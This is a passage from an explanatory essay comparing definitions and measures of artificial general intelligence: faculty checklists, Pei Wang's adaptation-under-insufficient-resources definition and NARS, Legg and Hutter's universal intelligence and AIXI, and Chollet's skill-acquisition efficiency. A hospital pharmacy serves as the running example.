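Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

This is the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and becomes the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, at p = −1. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (he uses a slightly higher total) to 24%.

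These figures depend partly on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean 0%, so he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number and reports 16% for GPT-5. If he had made that number a million times smaller, the result would have been about 4%. He also argues that 24% fits GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But percentages on different tests don't share a scale, so this agreement is weak evidence. The hospital would do better to set a minimum for each function it can't do without.

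### Google DeepMind's list

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different set of ten faculties. Eight are basic, and the last two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

| Google DeepMind's faculty | Nearest part of Hendrycks and colleagues' list |
|---|---|
| Perception | Visual and auditory processing; reading |
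| Generation (of text, speech and actions) | Writing; speech |
| Attention | No separate heading |
| Learning | Long-term memory storage |
| Memory | General knowledge; both kinds of long-term memory |
| Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | No separate heading |
| Executive functions, such as planning | Planning, under reasoning |
| Problem solving | Partly mathematics |
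| Social cognition | Understanding other minds, under reasoning |

Burnell and colleagues consider speed important but don't count it as a faculty. Both lists are based on research into human cognition, yet they differ, which suggests that the research doesn't settle how to divide a mind. Anyone who adopts either list should be ready to defend its divisions, because they affect the total, and a developer whose system has a poor memory would prefer the list with fewer headings for memory.

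Burnell and colleagues want to report a system's abilities as a profile rather than a total. For each faculty, testers would give the system private tasks, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms. They published the framework without scores for any real system, and found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

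Burnell and colleagues expect a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. As a pass mark for AGI, however, this standard would exclude most people. About half of the sample falls below the median on any one faculty, and if the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated to some extent, so the true share would be higher, but still less than half. A buyer can reasonably demand more than an ordinary person offers, but a definition of intelligence that most people fail does badly on Carnap's requirement of similarity.

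The two groups also differ over how a system may get its results. Burnell and colleagues consider what a system can do, not how it does it, and would usually test it together with its built-in tools. They admit that this is a problem, because a system that looks up a historical date on the internet has not shown that it remembers the date. Hendrycks and colleagues call such searching a contortion. The formula f ≈ g supports the approach of Burnell and colleagues, since it requires only that the mappings be similar. But a mapping that depends on an internet connection changes when the connection fails.

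### Do language models answer the complaint?

Brachman complained about parts that researchers had developed separately. Large language models acquired many functions, including writing, arithmetic, translation and some planning, from a single training process, so no engineer had to connect a grammar module to a reasoning module. This is close to Wang's unified strategy, although he did not have text prediction in mind as the core technique. It is good evidence that a system can gain many functions without anyone specifying each one. People who argue that these models are already AGI rely heavily on the breadth of their functions.

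It doesn't fully remove the problem of integration. Companies now connect their models to search engines, other software and sometimes further AI systems, so the products are partly hybrids. A language model can make the parts easier to connect because it can pass information between them in ordinary language. In the pharmacy, its message to the planner could specify that demand will be either 80 or 120. But the message could also omit this, and the parts would again work from different assumptions.

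Learning is the clearest remaining gap. A language model can pick up a new rule from the text it is given and apply it for the rest of a conversation. This normally doesn't change the model itself, so the model loses the rule when the text is removed. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues wrote that many current systems learn only during training or from the text they are given, and that robust systems should also learn and retain things over time.

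Engineers can work around this by saving notes and showing them to the model later. The hospital could test whether that is good enough. In January, a pharmacist would correct how the system handled a delayed delivery. In June, in a new conversation, she would give it a different delay to which the same lesson applies, without mentioning the first. If the system handled the second delay well, and could still apply past corrections after receiving hundreds of them, the managers would have little reason to care whether it used notes.

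Soar's chunking is another way to make learning last. *CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system that combines Soar with a language model. When Soar reaches an impasse that its own rules can't resolve, it queries the model, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. The language model doesn't change, and chunking could make a bad answer permanent just as easily as a good one. But the rules are in if-then form, so someone in a pharmacy could read each new one before the system used it.

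## Defining the goal by principle: adapting with too little knowledge and time

Suppose a supplier warns two hospitals that next week's saline may arrive late. At one hospital, every earlier warning from this supplier was a false alarm, so the ordering system does nothing. At the other, the wards ran out of saline after two similar warnings, so the system orders from another firm. The systems respond differently to the same problem, but each response is sensible given that system's history. A principle definition defines intelligence as one general rule that relates a system's whole experience to its behaviour.

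In Wang's notation, a computer C resembles a person H in principle if

A(C) = F(P(C)), A(H) = G(P(H)), F ≈ G

Here P(C) is everything the computer perceives over its life, A(C) is everything it does, and F is the rule that connects them. G is the corresponding rule for the person. A function definition also compares mappings, but each takes a single problem as input, whereas F takes a lifetime of perceptions. A computer whose experience is nothing like a person's can therefore meet the principle definition even if it behaves nothing like a person.

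The formula alone excludes very little, because every program has some F. Even the hospital's frozen ordering system has one, which ignores everything except the latest figures. Anyone who adopts a principle definition still has to state the principle. Most candidates describe a form of rationality in which a system makes the best decision it can from its experience so far. They differ in how much the system may know in advance and how much computing it may use.

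### Wang's definition

Since 1995, Wang has defined intelligence, in any system that processes information, as the ability to adapt to the system's environment while "operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The definition grew out of his impression that conventional programs and minds follow different design principles. A programmer builds a program to do something in a predetermined, correct way, while a mind does its best with whatever it has.

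Wang calls a system's knowledge sufficient for a problem if the system knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and its resources sufficient if it has the time and memory that the procedure takes. In his view, an intelligent system has to work without being assured of either, which means being finite, working in real time and being open.

Every real computer is finite, since its speed and memory are roughly constant at any given time. Wang adds that the system should manage these limits itself. His online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives the example of saving a file to a full disk, where the user, not the system, has to decide what to delete.

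Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment, even during other tasks, and that an answer loses value as time passes. An ordinary algorithm that takes three seconds gives no answer if the user stops it after two, and waiting longer than three doesn't improve the result. By contrast, a pharmacist who has to place an order before the supplier closes quickly forms a rough estimate and improves it until somebody interrupts her.

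An open system accepts any content that reaches it in a form it can read, even if the content contradicts its beliefs or requires something it has never done. An ordering program that rejects a message about a factory fire because it has no field for one is not open in this sense. A pharmacist can't easily turn away problems, but Wang thinks most AI systems accept only the tasks for which their limited resources are sufficient.

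Wang says that the shortage of knowledge and time exists when a task arrives. This is his answer to the objection that any system that solves a problem must have had enough of both. He also applies the condition to the system's overall situation, so an intelligent system may still know how to do some easy tasks perfectly.

### Adaptation as an attempt

Under these conditions nobody can guarantee a correct solution, because the future may differ from the past and the system never has time to consider every possibility. Wang therefore uses "adaptation" to mean the attempt to fit behaviour to past experience, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose the pharmacist buys extra antiviral drugs after three bad flu winters, but the fourth winter is mild and the drugs expire. Her decision wasted the hospital's money, but it was still adaptive by Wang's definition because it fit the winters she had seen.

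The change also has to happen within the lifetime of a single system. Evolution produces variations without regard to experience and keeps the ones that survive, so Wang treats it as a different process. Hammer and Lofthouse (2021), in *State of AI at the dawn of 2021*, give the example of a firefly that can detect and catch prey without learning how. They compare the evolution of its genes to the training of a neural network before release, because in both the learning ends before the individual starts work.

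Under this definition, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which Wang calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. A fixed program can therefore do its job very well without being intelligent, and a system that learns can be intelligent while it is still bad at everything. Wang expects a fixed system to be simpler and more efficient where little changes, and expects neither kind of system to cope where everything changes unpredictably. Intelligence is worth having between these extremes. In the earlier pharmacy example, which used invented figures, one edge of that range was a change every 463 orders.

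### Intelligence and computation

Solving a problem by computation means defining it as a mapping from valid inputs to outputs, finding an algorithm that carries out the mapping, and implementing the algorithm on a computer. The same input then gives the same output every time.

Wang describes three ways this can fail, and the pharmacy could run into all three. The problem may not be a well-defined mapping, as when a ward asks the pharmacist to "sort out" its medicines. It may have a definite answer that nobody has an algorithm for, such as which factory will close next. Or the algorithm may take too long, like the check of every combination of 60 medicines, which would take a computer more than 36,000 years. People deal with such problems imperfectly but well enough to live, and Wang thinks the word "intelligence" refers to this ability.

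Wang accepts that, under his definition, solving a problem no longer requires intelligence once programmers have a good algorithm for it. Many AI researchers complain that the public stops giving them credit as soon as they succeed. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang calls this "just fair", because a system with sufficient knowledge and resources for a problem needs only computation to solve it.

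Wang's system also runs on algorithms, but it combines their steps anew for each case. By the time somebody repeats a question, the system's beliefs have changed, so it may take different steps and reach a different answer.

This distinction depends on what one counts as the input. The system has no fixed mapping from single questions to answers, but it does have one from its entire history to answers (apart from any random choices), and that mapping is the F in Wang's formula. Wang is therefore contrasting two ways of organising a program, both of which are computation in the textbook sense. The contrast still matters to the hospital, because a fixed program that passed a test case will pass it again, while a system of Wang's kind might not.

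### How NARS weighs evidence

Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) has built-in rules of inference but no axioms, which here means beliefs about the world that it accepts permanently. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) explains how its logic comes from an idealised one, in which a system knows everything it needs and a statement is true if it follows from that knowledge and false otherwise. Without sufficient knowledge, every belief has to remain open to revision, and degrees of support from evidence replace "true" and "false".

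NARS records that support in two numbers. Let w⁺ be the amount of evidence for a statement and w the total amount of evidence for and against it. Then

frequency: f = w⁺ / w

confidence: c = w / (w + k)

where k is a constant, here set to 1. (In *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, a paper from 1993, Wang used 2.) Suppose a supplier delivers on time three times out of four, and is then late five times running:

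| | On time | Deliveries | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After four deliveries | 3 | 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| After nine deliveries | 3 | 9 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 9/10 = 0.90 |

The confidence rises even though the new evidence is negative, because it measures the total amount of evidence, positive and negative. It also determines how far apart the two possible frequencies are after the next delivery, a difference of 1 − c. After four deliveries, one more will make the frequency either 3/5 or 4/5, a difference of 0.20. After nine, one more will make it either 3/10 or 4/10, a difference of 0.10.

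The frequency alone does not show this difference. A supplier with 75 on-time deliveries out of 100 has the same frequency, 0.75, as the supplier with three out of four. One more late delivery would lower the first supplier's frequency to 0.74 and the second's to 0.60.

The same arithmetic handles contradictions. Suppose one pharmacist tells the system about the first four deliveries and another tells it about the last five. The first report gives f = 0.75 and c = 0.80, and the second gives f = 0 and c = 0.83. In classical logic, a system that believed the supplier was both reliable and not reliable could derive any conclusion at all. NARS instead uses each confidence to calculate the amount of evidence behind it, four deliveries and five, and adds them to get the second row of the table. This is correct only if the two reports cover different deliveries. Otherwise, the system would count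 some deliveries twice.

For decisions, some versions of NARS combine the two numbers into one, called the expectation. *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a programming language for NARS agents, describes a version that does this. The usual formula is

e = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5

The supplier's expectation is 0.70 after four deliveries and 0.35 after nine. A supplier the hospital has never used has a confidence of 0, so its expectation is 0.5. If the system used only these numbers, after four deliveries it would stay with the supplier it knew, and after the five late ones it would try the new supplier.

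Wang maintains that these truth values are not probabilities. An ordinary probability is a single number, and he doesn't think probability theory can describe every way beliefs change with experience, partly because a system with too little knowledge can't keep all its beliefs consistent. For a simple count like this one, however, the practical difference is small. With k = 1, the expectation is (w⁺ + 0.5) / (w + 1), a standard estimate in Bayesian statistics. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) compares NARS with Probabilistic Logic Networks, a rival system based on probability theory. It reports that the product of the two numbers each system gives a statement is often similar, at least when the system has very little information about how common the things in question are. The stronger argument for NARS is probably how it handles conflicting beliefs and limited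 time.

Simple counting can also be slow to reflect a change, a serious weakness in a system meant to adapt. If the supplier had been on time 300 times in 400 before the five late deliveries, its frequency would fall only from 0.75 to 0.74. A pharmacist would suspect a problem with the supplier much sooner. To do the same, NARS has to reason about when things happened as well as how often. Its logic has nine levels, which begin with statements about categories and then cover time, goals and finally the system itself.

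The rules also produce new beliefs. If the late supplier uses a certain warehouse, NARS can infer that other firms using that warehouse will be late too. A single case gives this guess a confidence of at most 0.5, so a few punctual firms would overturn it. Since every conclusion becomes a belief the system can use later, reasoning and learning are the same process in NARS.

### How NARS divides its time

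NARS usually has many tasks at once and can't process any of them exhaustively. It gives each task a priority based on experience and spends more time on tasks with higher priorities. Suppose it has time for 100 steps of inference before a supplier closes. In a simplified version, an antibiotic shortage with a priority of 0.80 would get about 80 steps, next month's rota at 0.15 about 15, and an old question about packaging at 0.05 about five. If a ward then reports that a patient is allergic to the proposed substitute, the new task takes time away from all the others, and NARS may never answer the packaging question.

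Experience also affects which beliefs the system uses for a task. The system forgets some of what it has learned, which frees time and space for the rest. Wang says that attention, forgetting and the association of ideas come from this one mechanism, without anyone programming them separately. He adds that NARS reproduces several well-known human biases, which he regards as inevitable in any system that adapts with too little knowledge and time.

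This may be psychologically realistic, but it is worrying in a pharmacy, because a system that has stored a patient's allergy could fail to retrieve it in time. The hospital should use a fixed program that always runs to check for allergies. Wang would presumably agree, since he advises against using NARS for any application whose designer already has an efficient solution.

### What NARS has done

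Hammer and Lofthouse, who develop NARS with Wang, describe a robot that had to find and pick up a bottle while learning to explore and avoid obstacles. A neural network trained beforehand recognised the objects, and a version of NARS called OpenNARS for Applications did the learning and planning as the robot moved. They demonstrated the system but gave no success rate and did not compare it with other methods.

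Hammer and Lofthouse also explain why they keep beliefs separate from goals. The most common kind of reinforcement learning teaches an agent which action earns the most reward in each situation. If the rewards change, the agent has to learn again. By contrast, an animal that discovered a stream while hunting can go straight back when it is thirsty. Similarly, a system that keeps beliefs separate from goals could learn which supplier delivers fastest while trying to prevent shortages, then use this knowledge when managers ask it to reduce waste.

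*Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, his annotated list of publications, includes a 2011 case study in medical diagnosis, a system for detecting unusual events in a "smart city" with Cisco, and a collision warning for drivers in a NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory project. The Cisco and NASA projects combined NARS with other techniques, so their results don't show how much NARS contributed.

The benchmark in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (April 2026) has a different limitation. It turns reasoning problems in ordinary language into programs in NARS's own language and runs them, but it includes only problems for which OpenNARS for Applications gave the expected answer. OpenNARS for Applications therefore gets every problem right by construction, and the benchmark mainly tests how well another system translates the problems. The scoring is also crude because it counts any frequency of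 at least 0.50 as "true", whatever the confidence. For example, a supplier would count as punctual even if half its deliveries were late.

These results are small compared with those of mainstream systems. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, completed about two-fifths of the varied freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Nothing on Wang's list covers nearly as wide a range of work, although the NARS project had been running for over 30 years by 2021.

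Wang would not consider this a fair contest. He designed NARS with almost no built-in skills, to investigate how a system can learn to solve problems beyond its current abilities. In a talk abstract, he describes it as a "fundamentally different vision of AGI" from the one that large language models imply. But after three decades, one might expect a system that can learn any job to do several difficult ones.

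### Bounded rationality and bounded optimality

Herbert Simon connected intelligence with limits before Wang did. In the 1950s, he introduced bounded rationality to explain how people actually make decisions. A person choosing a supplier, for example, doesn't work out every future consequence of the choice. She may stop at the first supplier that is good enough.

Wang acknowledges Simon's influence but thinks "bounded" is too weak a condition. A system with bounded resources can cope by accepting only tasks within its range, as the General Problem Solver did. Simon's condition roughly matches the finite part of Wang's, but it does not require a system to handle new kinds of task or to deal with tasks whenever they arrive. Wang also notes that Simon used the idea mainly to explain human behaviour and did not define AI by it.

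Stuart Russell came closer to a definition of AI with bounded optimality. In his formal version, the best program l* for a machine M in an environment E is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that can run on M

where V is the expected value of what the program does. Suppose the hospital has a thorough ordering program that takes two hours and a rough one that takes a minute. If the supplier closes in half an hour, the rough program is optimal, because the thorough one would deliver its excellent answer too late. On a computer ten times as fast, the thorough program would finish in 12 minutes and become the optimal one.

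Wang objects that NARS has to build its solutions from smaller parts, under unpredictable time pressure, rather than select from a given set of programs. But Russell's formula could still rank NARS against other programs, since NARS is itself a program that runs on some machine. The more serious problem with the formula is that somebody has to specify E, the environment, before calculating V. A designer may be able to do this for saline orders, but not for an open system that might encounter anything. Russell also judges a system by its success, whereas Wang judges it only by whether its attempt is well founded.

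### The commentaries of 2020

Wang's definition received the most agreement in a survey with 567 participants, and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* later made it the subject of a special issue in 2020. The editors invited 110 experts to respond, and the issue contains 20 commentaries. In one of them, Rapaport complained that Wang had defined only intelligence.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Wang that coping with too little knowledge is a key sign of intelligence, but they want success at tasks to count as well. They describe two kinds of system that his definition might wrongly exclude. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge, and so many backup methods, that it never runs short. Bees come close to this in navigation, because they use landmarks, the sun, polarised light on cloudy days and a running record of their own movement.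 A "Fragile Genius" does something brilliant but can't cope when conditions change, such as a composer of great symphonies who can't feed himself. Crosby and Shevlin think most of us are Fragile Geniuses, since few people could find food or build a shelter without modern society.

The composer is the easier case for Wang. No known algorithm produces great symphonies, so someone who writes them is already working with insufficient knowledge, even if he cannot cook. Wang's article also allows for some tasks that a system knows perfectly, but Crosby and Shevlin ask about an expert with ample knowledge in every domain, which is a harder case. Wang would have to say that such an expert was intelligent while acquiring this knowledge and now acts on something like instinct. Few people would describe a master pharmacist that way, so the definition loses some of the similarity to ordinary usage that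 Carnap asked for.

Their proposal would also help to rank systems. Two systems that order stock might both revise their forecasts after every delivery, while one keeps causing shortages. Wang allows that one system can be more intelligent than another, for example by adapting more efficiently, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure efficiency without referring to results.

Stone, who wants many definitions to coexist, objects to using any narrow one to decide what counts as AI research. Wang had already written that no working definition of AI is the correct one and that he expected no consensus soon. They disagree more clearly about regulation. Stone wants separate policies for each sector, because AI is not one thing. Wang wants the law to distinguish between systems whose designers determine their behaviour and systems that get most of their knowledge from their own experience.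 A hospital regulator could reasonably do both by writing rules specific to medicines and repeatedly inspecting any system that keeps learning.

The warmest response came from the computer scientist Kristinn Thórisson, who called Wang's definition the most important one anyone had proposed. He was an editor of the special issue and has written several papers with Wang, so his view is not independent. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, Thórisson (2020) still finds "adaptation" too loose, since even sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. He proposes "discretionarily constrained adaptation", meaning that the system or someone else can place any constraint on how it adapts. His examples include doing the dishes before noon and without breaking any.

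Wang's explanation already rules out sand, which doesn't process information, and evolution, which doesn't happen within one lifetime. His condition of openness also covers constraints that come from other people. Thórisson adds that a system should be able to invent constraints for itself, as when a pharmacist decides to finish her orders by noon to free the afternoon for the wards. He also thinks a long working definition is often better than a short one, which may leave out something essential. This conflicts with Wang's preference for simplicity, but it suits Wang's definition, which needs pages of explanation anyway.

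Bowen Xu, a researcher at Wang's university, later took a similar approach. In *What is Meant by AGI?*, he defines general intelligence as adaptation to open environments "according to certain principles using limited resources". He leaves researchers to specify the principles, which are the disputed part, so more people could agree to the definition, but someone trying to build such a system would learn less from it.

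Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, preferred John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". According to an online summary of his commentary, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Sutton thinks that whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer. Someone who wants a warm room can usefully think of a thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, while someone repairing the thermostat does better to think about its parts. Sutton therefore describes a goal-achieving system as one that people understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanism. By this standard a fixed chess program could be highly intelligent, whereas Wang would call it computation rather than intelligence, however well it played.

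Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already attacked the condition of insufficient resources in 2007, calling any such addition to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If somebody invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they argued, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Nor would anyone consider a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. In *A General Theory of Intelligence* Wang replies that limited resources are a defining feature of intelligence, and that a system with limited resources won't necessarily come to resemble an unlimited one as it gets more of them. (Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI assumes unlimited computing.)

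The rat example shows that a smaller brain shouldn't earn extra credit, but Wang gives none. The powerful computer is a better objection. Wang can reply that a faster machine would still lack the information to predict how bad next winter's flu will be, so it would still have to adapt with insufficient knowledge. But this reply depends on the shortage of knowledge, so it gives less support to including a shortage of computing time in the definition.

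### The charge of physics envy

Critics of principle definitions sometimes accuse those who support them of "physics envy". Physicists can explain a falling apple and the moon's orbit by the same law, and some AI researchers hope for an equally neat law of intelligence. Marvin Minsky thought the mind too complicated and varied for such a law. The mind may be more like a hospital, which runs on hundreds of arrangements that different people made for different reasons.

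A simple principle can cover varied phenomena. Natural selection explains a great deal about all living things, which are at least as varied as mental processes. But nobody could use it to work out how to build a liver. Wang's principle might similarly be true of every intelligent system and still leave engineers with most of the work to do. It does settle some design decisions, such as making every belief revisable and letting tasks compete for time, so it meets Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness to some extent, though those decisions may not lead to a capable system.

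Wang concedes that most people will remain unconvinced until a system built on such a definition is widely accepted as intelligent. But building NARS can't show that Wang's principle is right, because NARS follows it by design. A better test would be to give NARS and a conventional learning system the same year of experience in the pharmacy, then move both to an unrelated job without reprogramming either. If NARS learned the new job much faster, that would be stronger evidence for the principle than another project in which NARS is one component among several.

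## Turning a principle into a score

If NARS and the conventional system both learn the new job, the managers can't use Wang's definition to tell which did better. A principle can guide a design, but comparing two systems requires a measure. Legg and Hutter proposed one that adds up what a system achieves in every possible environment. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed another that compares the skill a system gains with what it needed to gain that skill.

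### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two 50-cent coins. It wins both coins if it is right and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, "one head" wins half the time and any other guess wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

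The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

where

- π is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, between 0 and 1.
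- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter can't count all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the facts. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 next. Unequal weights also mean that the usual No Free Lunch theorems don't apply to the definition.

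Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It works like this:

1. AIXI starts with every computable environment and gives each a weight of 2^(−K).
2. After each observation, it raises the weights of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the others.
3. It considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the environments by weight.

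Suppose a supplier has delivered on time four times. "Always on time" and "on time four times, then always late" fit the record equally well. If the second hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe, AIXI assigns it a probability 1,024 times lower. A single late delivery rules out the first hypothesis because it no longer fits the record.

Even AIXI can fail through bad luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Answering "yes" wins the note each time until the thirteenth, when the stranger shoots anyone who says it. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. Wang would agree, since he counts a well-founded attempt as adaptation even if it fails. But Legg and Hutter measure success, and rely on averaging over all environments to cancel out bad luck.

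### A specialist against a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments, each a job in the pharmacy. A specialist does the first job perfectly and fails at the others, while a generalist earns half the possible reward in each.

| Job | Complexity K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering saline | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ordering flu drugs | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
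| Finding substitutes | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.5** | **0.4375** |

The specialist scores higher because its only task is also the simplest. Legg and Hutter's own example of a specialist, Deep Blue, scores poorly because chess is complex and therefore has a small weight. They rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the most rewarding action.

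But complexity depends on the reference machine. A different machine might have short built-in commands for flu drugs and substitutes but none for saline. If saline has a complexity of 3 and the other two jobs have 1 and 2, the specialist's score falls to 0.125. The generalist's score is still 0.4375, which is now the higher of the two, although neither system has changed.

Changing the reference machine can change any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. But two bits were enough to reverse the ranking in the example, and a difference of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of more than 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machine was simple.

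Leike and Hutter later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that AIXI gets the highest score only if the scorer uses AIXI's own reference machine. They describe a set of weights that gives 99.9% of the total to a single environment, in which one first action leads to full reward forever and another to none. An agent's first action therefore determines whether it scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards. For any version of AIXI, a scorer can choose weights that make its first action the wrong one. Other weights give an agent that does nothing close to the highest possible score.

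The choice of machine can also make AIXI behave badly. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior, a set of starting weights that keeps AIXI in a given routine by making any departure look disastrous. Suppose AIXI orders from a poor supplier and expects 30% of the possible reward if it stays. Its starting weights put the odds at ten to one that any other order will cut off all supplies forever. Even if the alternative is otherwise perfect, AIXI expects only 1/11 of the possible reward, or about 9%, from trying it, so it stays. Experience never lowers those odds, because the two possibilities look the same to an agent that never switches. In a prediction task, the same method can make AIXI get only a third of the answers right, when tossing a coin would get half.

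Leike and Hutter call such contrived machines unnatural, but forbidding them would require a satisfactory test of which machines are natural, and nobody has found one. Requiring a short translation to some accepted machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose that machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. This weakens the claim that the measure is "universal" more than it weakens the method. The hospital could still weight its own jobs and add up the results, as long as it admitted that it had chosen the weights.

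*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The pharmacy example gives some reason to doubt that appeal, since supply problems don't become rarer just because they take longer to describe.

### A score that nobody can compute

No program can work out K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly or build AIXI. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition of intelligence rather than a practical test. They compare intelligence with randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern, even though nobody can check a sequence for every pattern. If mathematicians defined it by a fixed list of tests instead, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

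A practical test would run an agent in a large sample of environments and weight the results. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. One way around the uncomputable Kolmogorov complexity, K, is to count the running time of each environment's program as well as its length. Slow environments then count for less, but the test still doesn't penalise a slow agent.

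A universal intelligence score does not depend on how much computing the agent uses. An agent that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would score as well as one that worked the answers out, and Legg and Hutter write that they "simply do not care" which it does. They consider efficiency important but treat it as a separate quantity, the intelligence a system achieves per unit of computing. This division is clear, but it leaves engineers with the harder task of deciding which of AIXI's calculations to leave out so that an ordinary computer can approximate its perfect performance.

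### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet objects to measuring skill at all. A developer can buy skill at almost any known task, either by programming the solution or by supplying unlimited training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far it had to generalise. His formula, slightly simplified in notation, is

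I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

where

- ω is the value that people place on being good at the task.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it.
- C is a curriculum, a course of experience that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers all such courses, so a system that succeeds only some of the time scores less.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that is still missing from the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits its training perfectly.
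- P is the system's priors, the share of the solution that it had at the start.
- E is its experience, the relevant new information it received, measured on the same scale.

Suppose three systems learn to run the pharmacy's orders equally well. The figures are invented, and ω, θ and the probability of success are all set to 1.

| | Priors P | Experience E | Difficulty GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
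| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Programmed in advance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A capability test would give all three the same score. Chollet's measure gives no credit to the one whose programmer wrote the solution, and Wang would similarly call it computation, not intelligence. Unlike Wang, Chollet also gives no credit for an attempt that never reaches the required skill.

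GD also puts Chollet at odds with Occam's razor. Suppose a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. If the next point, −0.1, is also true, that rule fails, but a program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would be right. Chollet thinks preparing for an uncertain future often means keeping information that was not needed in the past.

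Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter more openly about scope. He compares intelligence with physical fitness: the human body evolved for the savanna and can also swim lakes and climb Everest, but it would be useless on Venus. Human intelligence has limits too, since people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. Chollet therefore calls universal intelligence an unsound goal and would measure AI on tasks that matter to people. His formula makes the choice of tasks explicit in ω, whereas in Legg and Hutter's formula it depends on the reference machine.

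His formula has some of the same weaknesses, because P, E and GD all depend on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general. It also leaves out computing, time, energy and risk, though Chollet suggests researchers could add them. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning skills efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

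### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet published his definition with a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average. The second grid in each pair is made by applying a rule to the first, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line until it hits an obstacle. The player then sees a new first grid and has to draw the second, with every cell correct. The original version allowed three tries.

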